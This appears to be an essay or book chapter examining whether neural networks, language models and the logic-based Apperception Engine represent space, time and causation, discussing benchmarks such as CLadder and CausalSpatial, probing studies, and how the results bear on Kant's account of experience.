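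A question of this kind might describe a garden in which watering affects flowering and nothing else affects both. It then states that 35 per cent of unwatered plants flower, compared with 60 per cent of watered ones, and asks whether watering a plant will increase its chance of flowering. Because nothing affects both watering and flowering, seeing and doing agree here:

P(flower | do(water)) − P(flower | do(no water)) = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

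Learning systems can acquire structured representations of space, time and causation. Suppose a gardener estimates the effect of water by subtracting the average growth of unwatered plants from that of watered plants. If the gardener had mostly watered plants in the sunniest bed, the difference would mix the effect of water with the effect of sun, and the gardener would need separate figures for each bed. The right calculation therefore depends on how the causal graph is described.

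In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found that current reasoning models regularly get over 90 per cent right. The earliest models had scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Taken alone, these results would suggest that language models have learned to make causal inferences.

But Clarke and colleagues also found that a model can answer many questions like the one about watering just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". This shortcut works almost perfectly even for questions that give as many as seven probabilities. The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It answered 87 per cent correctly without representing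 any causal graph.

Removing the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing one or all of the probabilities made the questions impossible to answer by calculation, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

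Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. That seems plausible, but some of their evidence has other explanations. If a question doesn't mention sunny beds, a sensible reader will assume there is no such complication and subtract. If only one of the two probabilities is missing and the other is 90 per cent, the missing one is probably lower. The results reveal a serious flaw in the benchmark, because a model can do well on CLadder without using the causal graph, but they don't show that the models can't use one.

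Clarke and colleagues also tested frontier models on CounterBench, a separate set of questions about what would have happened otherwise. The models scored between 49 and 52 per cent, no better than guessing, which suggests that their success doesn't carry over to new questions. But the random forest, which used only surface features, scored 79 per cent on CounterBench, so the same surface patterns should have helped the frontier models if they had learned them. Clarke and colleagues accept that the models must be relying on something different. It is therefore unclear how much current models infer, even though many of the newest scores are above 90 per cent.

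### Learning to experiment by watching

In Corr2Cause and CLadder, a model can't gather evidence beyond what it is given. People often find causes by gathering more evidence, and *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system can learn to do this just from records of others' experiments.

One experiment used small invented worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and new causal links between them. In each world, an expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. A transformer was trained to predict the expert's actions and never tried any of its own during training.

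In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where the strongest influence on E came through D. The network set each variable, found the new link and used it, with results close to the best possible. If it had only recalled which variables usually matter, it would have ignored D.

Simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the largest E or relying on correlations, could also have done fairly well. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these. Another version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered. The network experimented on the right five even when that combination was new to it.

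This is consistent with the theorems about observation because the network could intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments showed that it needed to. It had learned from the records a method for finding causal links, and it applied that method in each new world.

This matters for a model trained on text because people write about how they investigate as well as what they find. Someone fixing a lamp might write that she changed the bulb, then the fuse, then the plug, and explain what each step ruled out. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, could use such examples.

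In one task, the language model Chinchilla was given objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature it was. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then solve a new case in which the relevant feature was texture, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

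Explanations also helped when the training data were ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward could have depended on any of the three. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied causal information that was missing from the events, much like the sentence about wealth and chocolate.

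Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds were small and tidy. The expert also tried every relevant variable, which is rarely possible outside such a world. Lange and Kording describe how people instead form a few hypotheses and choose actions likely to distinguish between them. The network learned from an expert that always experimented well, whereas the internet contains many accounts of people who change several things at once and credit the wrong one. Still, these experiments are the best evidence here that training on records can produce inference as well as recall.

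### What would happen if it moved?

People can often predict what an action will do without trying it. Someone who sees a toy car pointing at a vase knows that pushing the car forward might break the vase. *Causal Spatial* (2026) introduced the CausalSpatial benchmark, which tests whether models can make such predictions from a single picture.

The benchmark has four kinds of question. Models must predict whether a moving object will hit another, whether one object will fit inside another, what an object will hide when it moves, and where an object such as a billiard ball will go. For some collision questions, they must also predict whether removing a third object would change the outcome. Harder questions involve several objects instead of two. People checked the answers, which came from a physics simulation.

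The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Models could answer "not sure", which counted as wrong.

| | Collision, two objects | Collision, several objects | Path, two objects | Path, several objects | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 40.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 30.7 | 53.1 | 65.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (thinking) | 53.0 | 35.1 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
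| Random guessing | 23.6 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 32.1 | 28.6 |

People did far better than the models overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than people at predicting paths among several objects. The human scores come from only three people, so small differences mean little. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models generally identified the objects and their positions correctly, but then produced plausible reasoning that departed from what the picture showed. One model's explanation was that a banana would not fit in a box because the banana was longer than the box was deep, which the picture did not support.

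One test measured how much of the problem was prediction by giving another version of Qwen3-VL-30B pictures of what actually happened next. The model's accuracy on collisions rose from 47 to 61 per cent for two objects and from 30 to 52 per cent for several. That closed about a third of the gap with people for two objects and almost half for several. The model could see the outcome, so the rest of the gap can't come from failing to predict it and must come from misreading the pictures or the questions.

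CausalSpatial comes close to testing Kant's requirement that the object with a position be the same one that acts on its neighbours. A model could represent where a car is and that moving cars break vases, yet fail to combine the two. But low scores don't show whether a model lacks one of these representations or the ability to combine them, and poor visual perception seems to explain much of the low performance.

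### Looking for causes in the activations

None of these tests examines a model's activations. Researchers have often changed activations and observed different outputs, as when holding one neuron at a fixed value changed the decade that Llama-2 wrote. Such experiments show that the neuron affects the output, but not that the model represents causes. To represent them, its activations would have to encode, for example, that the first dog's barking sets off the second dog's and not the other way round.

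In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) looked for causal structure in networks trained on Othello and chess. They treated each move as a variable and the rescaled attention weights from the last attention layer as the total influence of one move on another. Attention weights determine how much each earlier move contributes to the network's calculation for the current one.

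In a causal model where every effect is a weighted sum, let G be the table of direct influences and I the identity matrix. The total influences are then

M = I + G + G² + G³ + …

because influence can also travel through intermediate steps. Suppose the first move affects the second with weight 0.5, and the second affects the third with weight 0.4. The first then has a total influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the third, although no arrow joins them.

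To distinguish direct from indirect influence, the method computes MMᵀ, whose entries are covariances, which measure how far two variables vary together. In this example, the first and third moves have a covariance of 0.2. The covariance of the second with each of the others is 0.5, and its own variance is 1.25. Accounting for the second move leaves

0.2 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0

so the method draws no arrow from the first move to the third. In one real Othello game, it drew an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, which was legal only because the first had flipped a particular disc. It drew no arrow from Black's first move to White's reply, which did not depend on it.

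The networks had trained only on games that people were trying to win. Rohekar and colleagues then tested them on random legal games. The networks were more likely to predict a legal move when the method could recover a clear causal structure from their attention. In Othello, removing the parts of the last layer with the clearest structure also harmed performance more than removing the parts with the least clear structure.

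These results suggest that the networks use information about which moves depend on which, but there are reasons to doubt that they have a causal model. The network can attend only to earlier moves, so the method doesn't have to discover which way the arrows point. A game's resemblance to the training games might also explain both the clear structure and the legal predictions. Rohekar and colleagues say that the attention weights directly support only the first of Pearl's levels, seeing. Their Othello network was also the championship version, which failed to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, so any causal structure it has is not enough to make it consistent.

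Evidence of this kind is even harder to find for language models. The study of fruits on a hidden grid by Matsutani and colleagues is a useful comparison, because it both read a graph from the activations and removed it. Their probe turned the activations for each fruit u into a point zᵤ, and gave two fruits u and v the probability

σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²)

of being neighbours, where β is a learned number and σ turns any number into a probability. This is a sensible way to look for a map, because the distance from lime to fig is the same as the distance from fig to lime. For the same reason, it can't find causes. A probe for causal arrows would have to give different answers for "lime affects fig" and "fig affects lime".

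A researcher could look for such arrows by giving a language model stories about two unfamiliar machines, one of which sets off the other. The researcher would need to vary which machine is mentioned first, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by tracking word order. If the probe could identify the cause, the researcher would reverse the arrow in the activations and ask the model what happens when someone unplugs each machine, and the two answers should swap. None of the studies here reports an experiment like this, so there is much less internal evidence that language models represent causal direction than that they represent places and dates.

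The edits to the board represented in Othello-GPT, a small network trained on a simple world, are better evidence of a representation guiding predictions than anyone has for latitude in Llama-2, although they concern the state of the board more than the rules that change it. The force that Liu and colleagues read from their small planet network is a causal quantity, since it determines how the planet's motion changes. To test whether the network uses this force in its predictions, the next step would be to change it in the activations and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

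## How much structure must be built in before learning starts?

The networks in the earlier experiments started with random weights, but their designers had already decided how the network would receive the order of its inputs, which inputs would count as neighbours and what the network would have to predict. If those decisions already encode spatial and temporal structure, finding that structure in the trained network is less surprising.

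### What ordinary networks are given

In a transformer, attention computes each word's new activations as a weighted sum over other words, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If every word could attend to every other and the network had no other information about order, it would compute the same activations for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", and no amount of training could change that. Designers usually solve this by adding a position code to each word, a list of numbers that differs from one position to the next.

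Most language models also use one-way attention, meaning that a word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. This stops the network from seeing the word it has to predict, but it also lets the network work out positions. Suppose a text begins with a start marker, and an attention head averages everything so far. If the marker has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the head's output at token t is 1/t, which is 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.1 at the tenth. With two-way attention, the output would be the same at every position. In 2022, Adi Haviv and colleagues trained one-way language models without position codes and found that they predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. Probes could also recover each token's position from the models' activations.

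Position codes are therefore convenient but not necessary in these models, as long as the architecture preserves word order in some other way. Training can't restore an order that the architecture throws away. This requirement is the closest that language models come to Kant's claim that a learner must already represent time to notice that one thing follows another. But it applies only to the order of the words, not of the events they describe.

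Image networks often get more help. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights w across the picture and computes

output(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · image(x + i, y + j)

where i and j run over a few neighbouring pixels. Since the weights are the same at every position, moving the picture one pixel to the right moves the output one pixel to the right. A network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

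The structure built into a convolutional network looks more like a form of intuition, because it orders every picture the same way, whatever the picture shows. However, it orders pixels on a flat surface, not objects in a room. A ball that rolls away from the camera shrinks in the picture, and shifting the pixels can't undo that. Networks can also learn much of this structure. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut pictures into patches and gave each patch a position code that started out random. After training, patches near each other had similar codes. The network needed more pictures than a convolutional one to do as well, so the main benefit of the built-in structure had been to reduce the amount of data needed.

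Language models usually learn by predicting the next word, but this builds in little about the direction of time in the world, since the next word may well describe something that happened earlier. Next-word prediction is convenient because any text provides many training examples with known answers. The prediction target also doesn't have to come after the input. BERT learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and V-JEPA learned by filling in hidden parts of videos.

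### A system built on Kant's plan

At the other extreme, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, designed a learner, the Apperception Engine, around Kant's account of experience. "Apperception" means combining separate perceptions into a coherent whole. They argue that to make sense of a sequence of sensor readings, a learner must not only predict the next one but also interpret the readings as coming from lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

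The engine is software that searches for a program written in a simple logical language. Its input is a sequence of sensor readings, some of which may be missing, at numbered steps. Its designers also supply the kinds of objects and properties that appear in the readings, and constraints such as "each sensor is either on or off". Without that constraint, the engine could explain a flickering light as being always both on and off.

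The engine looks for a theory made up of objects, starting facts, rules and constraints. Static rules determine what else is true at the same step, and causal rules determine what will be true at the next. A fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. The engine can add objects and properties that no sensor reports. No rule can refer to a particular object or time, so the engine can't explain a reading with a rule that applies only to sensor A at step 4.

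The theory must reproduce every reading and also meet four conditions of unity, which the team took from Kant:

- *Spatial unity*: at every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects.
- *Conceptual unity*: every property or relation appears in some constraint, as "on" and "off" do when each rules out the other.
- *Static unity*: everything true at one step is consistent with all the constraints and static rules.
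- *Temporal unity*: causal rules connect each step to the next.

The engine doesn't need to check temporal unity separately, because it generates each step from the one before. Many theories meet all four conditions, so the engine looks for the smallest, measured by the number of starting facts plus the number of conditions and conclusions in the rules. It first limits how many objects, properties and rules a theory may have, and a general-purpose solver finds the smallest theory within those limits. It then tries other limits, allowing more and more complicated theories, and returns the smallest theory it has found when time runs out.

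### Two sensors and a hidden third

*Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sensors, A and B, over ten steps. A question mark marks a missing reading.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| B | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

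One theory treats each sensor as a separate machine that cycles through three hidden states. The sensor is on in the first two states and off in the third. Sensor B starts in the first state and sensor A in the second. The theory contains four starting facts, two for the states and two to link the sensors for spatial unity. It also contains six rules, each with one condition and one conclusion, so its size is 4 + 6 × 2 = 16.

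Another theory adds a third, unobserved sensor, C. The three form a ring, in which A passes its reading to B, B to C, and C back to A. This theory has six starting facts (three readings and three links) and only two rules. Under the first rule, if X is on and Y is to its right, Y will be on at the next step. The second rule is the same for "off". Each rule has two conditions and one conclusion, so the theory's complexity is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, and the engine ranks it above the first theory.

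If A and B start on and C starts off, then at step 2 B receives "on" from A, C receives "on" from B, and A receives "off" from C. The pattern repeats every three steps. It also gives the missing values: A was off at step 5, B was off at step 9, and A and B were both on at steps 1 and 10.

The two theories predict the same readings of A and B however long the sequence continues, but they differ about interventions. If someone switched A off at step 4, the ring theory implies that B would go off at step 5, while the theory of separate machines implies that B would stay on. So the readings can't justify the engine's choice, which comes entirely from its preference for short theories. As with the barking dogs, predicting the effects of interventions from observations takes an assumption. The engine's rules are causal in the sense that each state follows from the last by a general law, but they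 may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody intervened.

### What the engine could do

Evans and colleagues tested the 2019 engine on five kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which it got every hidden reading right, and what happened when they removed parts of the design.

| Task | Number | Full engine | Without spatial unity | Without conceptual unity | Without preferring short theories |
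|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 5.3 | 96.7 |
| Rhythms and tunes | 30 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| Letter sequences | 30 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 |
| Light and touch combined | 20 | 85.0 | – | – | – |
| Objects hidden by others | 20 | 90.0 | – | – | – |

The cellular automata were rings of 11 cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depended on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The engine received 11 separate readings, with no information about which cells were next to each other. Its designers had built in the requirement that the cells be connected, but not their arrangement. In one case the engine invented a relation that works like "to the right of", used it to arrange the cells in order, and found two rules that replaced the eight in the usual description.

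One of the letter sequences began b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b. The engine explained it with a sensor that moves round three hidden cells. Two of the cells always contain b, and the third starts with a and advances by one letter each time the sensor visits it.

This is close to Kant's example of the house and the ship. When the reading changes from b to a at the start, the sensor has moved while the cells have stayed the same, as when an eye moves from the roof of a house to a window. When the middle cell goes from a to b to c, the cell itself is changing, as the ship's position does. The engine found this distinction in a list of letters, with only the order of the alphabet as background knowledge. But it did not have to discover the time steps, because they were already numbered.

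The engine also did well on tasks in which objects went out of view. Objects moved along rows at different speeds, and a row of eyes looked up from below, so a nearer object could hide one farther away. The engine correctly filled in the positions of the hidden objects in 18 of 20 tasks. Unlike an ordinary network, it doesn't have to learn that objects persist, because every object in its theories does so by design.

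Evans and colleagues compared the engine's predictions with those of two small neural networks, which did far worse. But each network was trained on a single sequence containing less than 300 bits of information. The researchers also didn't give the networks convolutional structure, which they acknowledge would have helped considerably with the cellular automata. They call this the only fair comparison, because the engine also saw just one sequence and had no information about how the sensors were arranged. The comparison is reasonable for testing which system learns most from very little data, but it isn't evidence about what a network can learn from a great deal.

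### Which Kantian conditions mattered?

Evans and colleagues say in their introduction that performance got noticeably worse when any one of the four conditions was removed, but they give results for removing only two. Removing one of these, spatial unity, hardly mattered. The engine solved four fewer of the 256 cellular automata, one fewer of the 30 letter sequences and just as many tunes. They admit that they assumed this condition was useful "in deference to Kant", and that some domains may not need it. They note that the philosopher P. F. Strawson had also questioned whether it was necessary.

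Conceptual unity mattered a great deal because of how this engine represents change. In its language, a fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Without the constraints that conceptual unity requires, no two facts are incompatible, so a sensor that turns on and then off counts as both on and off from then on. A learner that recorded change differently might not have this problem.

Spatial unity is also much weaker than Kant's claim that all places belong to one space. To prove that every sequence has some unified theory, Evans and colleagues add an object called the world and make everything else a part of it. This connects any two objects but gives no distance or direction between them. The condition rules out theories that leave some objects unconnected, and any further spatial structure has to come from the data or from the preference for short theories.

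### From symbols to pixels

The 2019 engine needed someone to turn its sensory input into symbols first. In the 2021 version, a neural network sorts raw inputs into classes, and the engine finds a theory about those classes. The network's weights are all 0 or 1, so the researchers could write the network in the same logical language as the theory's rules and have one solver find the weights and rules together.

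An obvious danger is that the network will put everything in one class, which makes for a very short theory in which nothing ever happens. The researchers prevented this by giving each combination of network and theory the score

−(length of theory) − Σ log₂(number of different inputs in the same class)

where the sum runs over the inputs in the sequence. For example, suppose the input is 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. If the network puts 00 and 01 in one class and 10 and 11 in another, the classes alternate. The theory then has length 5, with one starting fact and two rules of length two. Each of the six inputs belongs to a class of two, which costs log₂ 2 = 1, so the score is −5 − 6 = −11. If the network puts all four inputs in one class, the theory has length 1 but each input costs log₂ 4 = 2, for a score of −1 − 12 = −13. So the engine keeps the distinction.

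The theory can also change how the engine classifies an image. In one experiment, the inputs were sequences of handwritten digits, and a network already trained to recognise digits produced the possible readings of each image. The network rated one image more likely to be a 6 than a 1, but the engine classified it as a 1 because that fitted a simple rule for the whole sequence. This worked well when a few of the images were ambiguous, but accuracy fell when most were.

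The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine received noisy 20-by-20-pixel pictures and the man's moves, and had to learn the network's weights as well as the rules. The researchers told it where the boundaries of the grid squares were. From ten games, it found three theories that correctly predicted the rest of the game. The researchers checked all three and found that one was correct for every map, of any size and with any number of blocks. Othello-GPT's narrow rules, by contrast, would not work on a board with a ninth row. Neural networks given many more games improved but never became perfectly accurate.

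That result took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory for just 17 pictures. The number of logical statements the solver has to consider grows exponentially with the length of the theory, so Evans and colleagues expected even an old video game like Pacman to be much harder. The engine's rules also have no exceptions or element of chance, and they can't describe continuous change, such as the flow of a liquid.

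Evans and colleagues argue that the engine's inductive bias is general enough for any domain that people can understand. This is plausible for its assumptions that objects last and that laws are general. But people also understand random events, such as dice rolls, and continuous change, such as a river's flow, which the engine can't represent. Most of the engine's restrictions come from its logical language, which the designers chose partly because short programs are easier to find.

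### Constructing space and time

A more thorough Kantian might object that the engine's time is only a sequence of numbered steps, supplied from outside. Soeteman (2022), in *Artificial Understanding*, compared the engine with the *Critique of Pure Reason* and built two systems to remove some of the differences. One extends the engine with geometric logic, which allows a rule's conclusion to be that one of several things is true, without specifying which.

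The other, the Figurative Apperception Engine, is named after Kant's "figurative synthesis", in which the mind combines what the senses deliver into space and time. It builds both as qualitative structures, made of relations instead of coordinates. For time, it starts with a set of events and axioms about how they can be ordered. For example, if a lamp was on for as long as a bell rang, and the bell stopped before a door opened, those relations give a partial order without a clock. For space, Soeteman uses a calculus of regions whose basic relation is connection between two regions.

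This system still has a good deal built in, but it now starts with rules that any layout must obey instead of a ready-made layout. This is closer to what Kant meant by a form. He thought people know in advance that any two events stand in some order in time, but have to find out which came first.

### Do these results bear on Kant?

In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) traces neural networks to empiricism and logic-based learning systems to rationalism, the two schools that Kant tried to combine. An empiricist could therefore take trained networks as support for empiricism. They start with random weights and a general learning rule, and some learn to represent a game board or a coarse map of the world that nobody described to them. Without built-in structure, a network often just needs more data. If experience can produce all this, Kant's a priori forms seem largely unnecessary.

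A Kantian can answer that none of the networks got space from unordered sensations, because their training data was already ordered. Designers present words in sequence and pixels in a grid, and some of the networks that developed grid-like units were trained on the animal's true coordinates. Language models have even more help, because they learn from text by people who already perceive things in space and time. A model that learns from guidebooks that Lyon is south-east of Paris has recovered spatial structure that the writers put there.

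This reply is stronger for time than for space. A list of Othello moves is ordered in only one dimension, and nothing in it gives the layout of the board. The program that controlled the simulated rat's head also had no spatial arrangement to start from. But every learner described here receives its inputs in order or has some other access to temporal order. So the evidence supports the empiricist account of how a system could acquire a particular spatial layout, but does little to challenge Kant's claim about time.

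Even a complete account of how a system learns to represent space wouldn't settle whether Kant was right, because his claim was about what experience presupposes. Evidence against him would have to concern whether experience of objects depends on an order in space and time. For instance, researchers could probe a network throughout training to see whether it tracks lasting objects and their causes before it places anything in a common space or time. If it did, and interventions confirmed that it was using those representations, that would be some evidence against the claim that experience of objects requires such an order, though a Kantian could still deny that the network had experience.

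How one reads Kant determines whether a working program is relevant to his arguments. Evans reads the first half of the *Critique* as a study of what any physical system must do to have experience, which an engineer can implement and test. He contrasts this reading with that of Strawson, who denied that such psychology was a legitimate inquiry. If Kant was only analysing what the concept of experience requires, the engine's scores can help evaluate a design inspired by him but not the validity of his arguments.

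The comparison may also not make sense for a system that perceives nothing, because Kant's forms order what the senses deliver. Evans points out that Kant uses "human" to mean any agent that perceives in space and time and has separate faculties for sensing and thinking. He also stresses that experience in Kant's sense is more than a collection of beliefs. A language model trained only on text seems to lack the faculty for sensing.

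The word "table" comes from somebody who had already recognised a table, whereas a nerve signal comes from light that a table reflected. The doubt about the comparison therefore seems justified for models that only read, though a defender could argue that tokens are the model's sensations, since nerve signals don't look like tables either. The doubt has much less force for V-JEPA or a robot with a camera.

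### Video generators and language models

Video generators have the opposite problem. When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it presented such models as a possible route to simulating the physical world, but acknowledged that Sora got basic interactions such as breaking glass wrong. A Kantian could say that such a generator has forms of intuition without categories, because it orders patches of colour in space and time but has no concept of a lasting object or a cause. The generator that Kang and colleagues tested fits that description well, since it turned a ball into a square partway through a video.

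The best reply is that Kant requires changes to follow rules, but doesn't require the rules to be correct. For centuries people had wrong ideas about how objects fall, yet they still experienced objects as falling. On this view, bad physics in a video shows only that the generator learned wrong rules. This reply works for the glass but not for the ball, because a rule about how a thing changes presupposes that it remains the same thing. Still, a video shows only the generator's output. To find out whether the generator represents an object as lasting, researchers would have to change the activations that represent it in one frame and check whether the same object changes in later frames.

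For language models, the corresponding dispute is about what Kant called synthesis, the combining of many representations into one. Attention does combine representations, so by the end of the story about Anna, the activations can combine information about the fever, the death and the burial. But Kant thought the combined parts must also fit into a single coherent experience, a requirement that the engine's unity conditions are meant to capture. When researchers edited a model to name Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, its answer about who ran Google stayed the same. The engine would have to reject any theory that broke one of its constraints in this way.

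In the model's defence, the engine is consistent only because its solver discards anything inconsistent, and people hold many beliefs that don't fit together. An edit from outside is also an unusual way to acquire a belief. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Soeteman suggests treating understanding as made up of many competences rather than as all or nothing. A language model could then be good at combining the information in a passage but poor at keeping the result consistent with everything else it represents, and researchers can test those two abilities separately.
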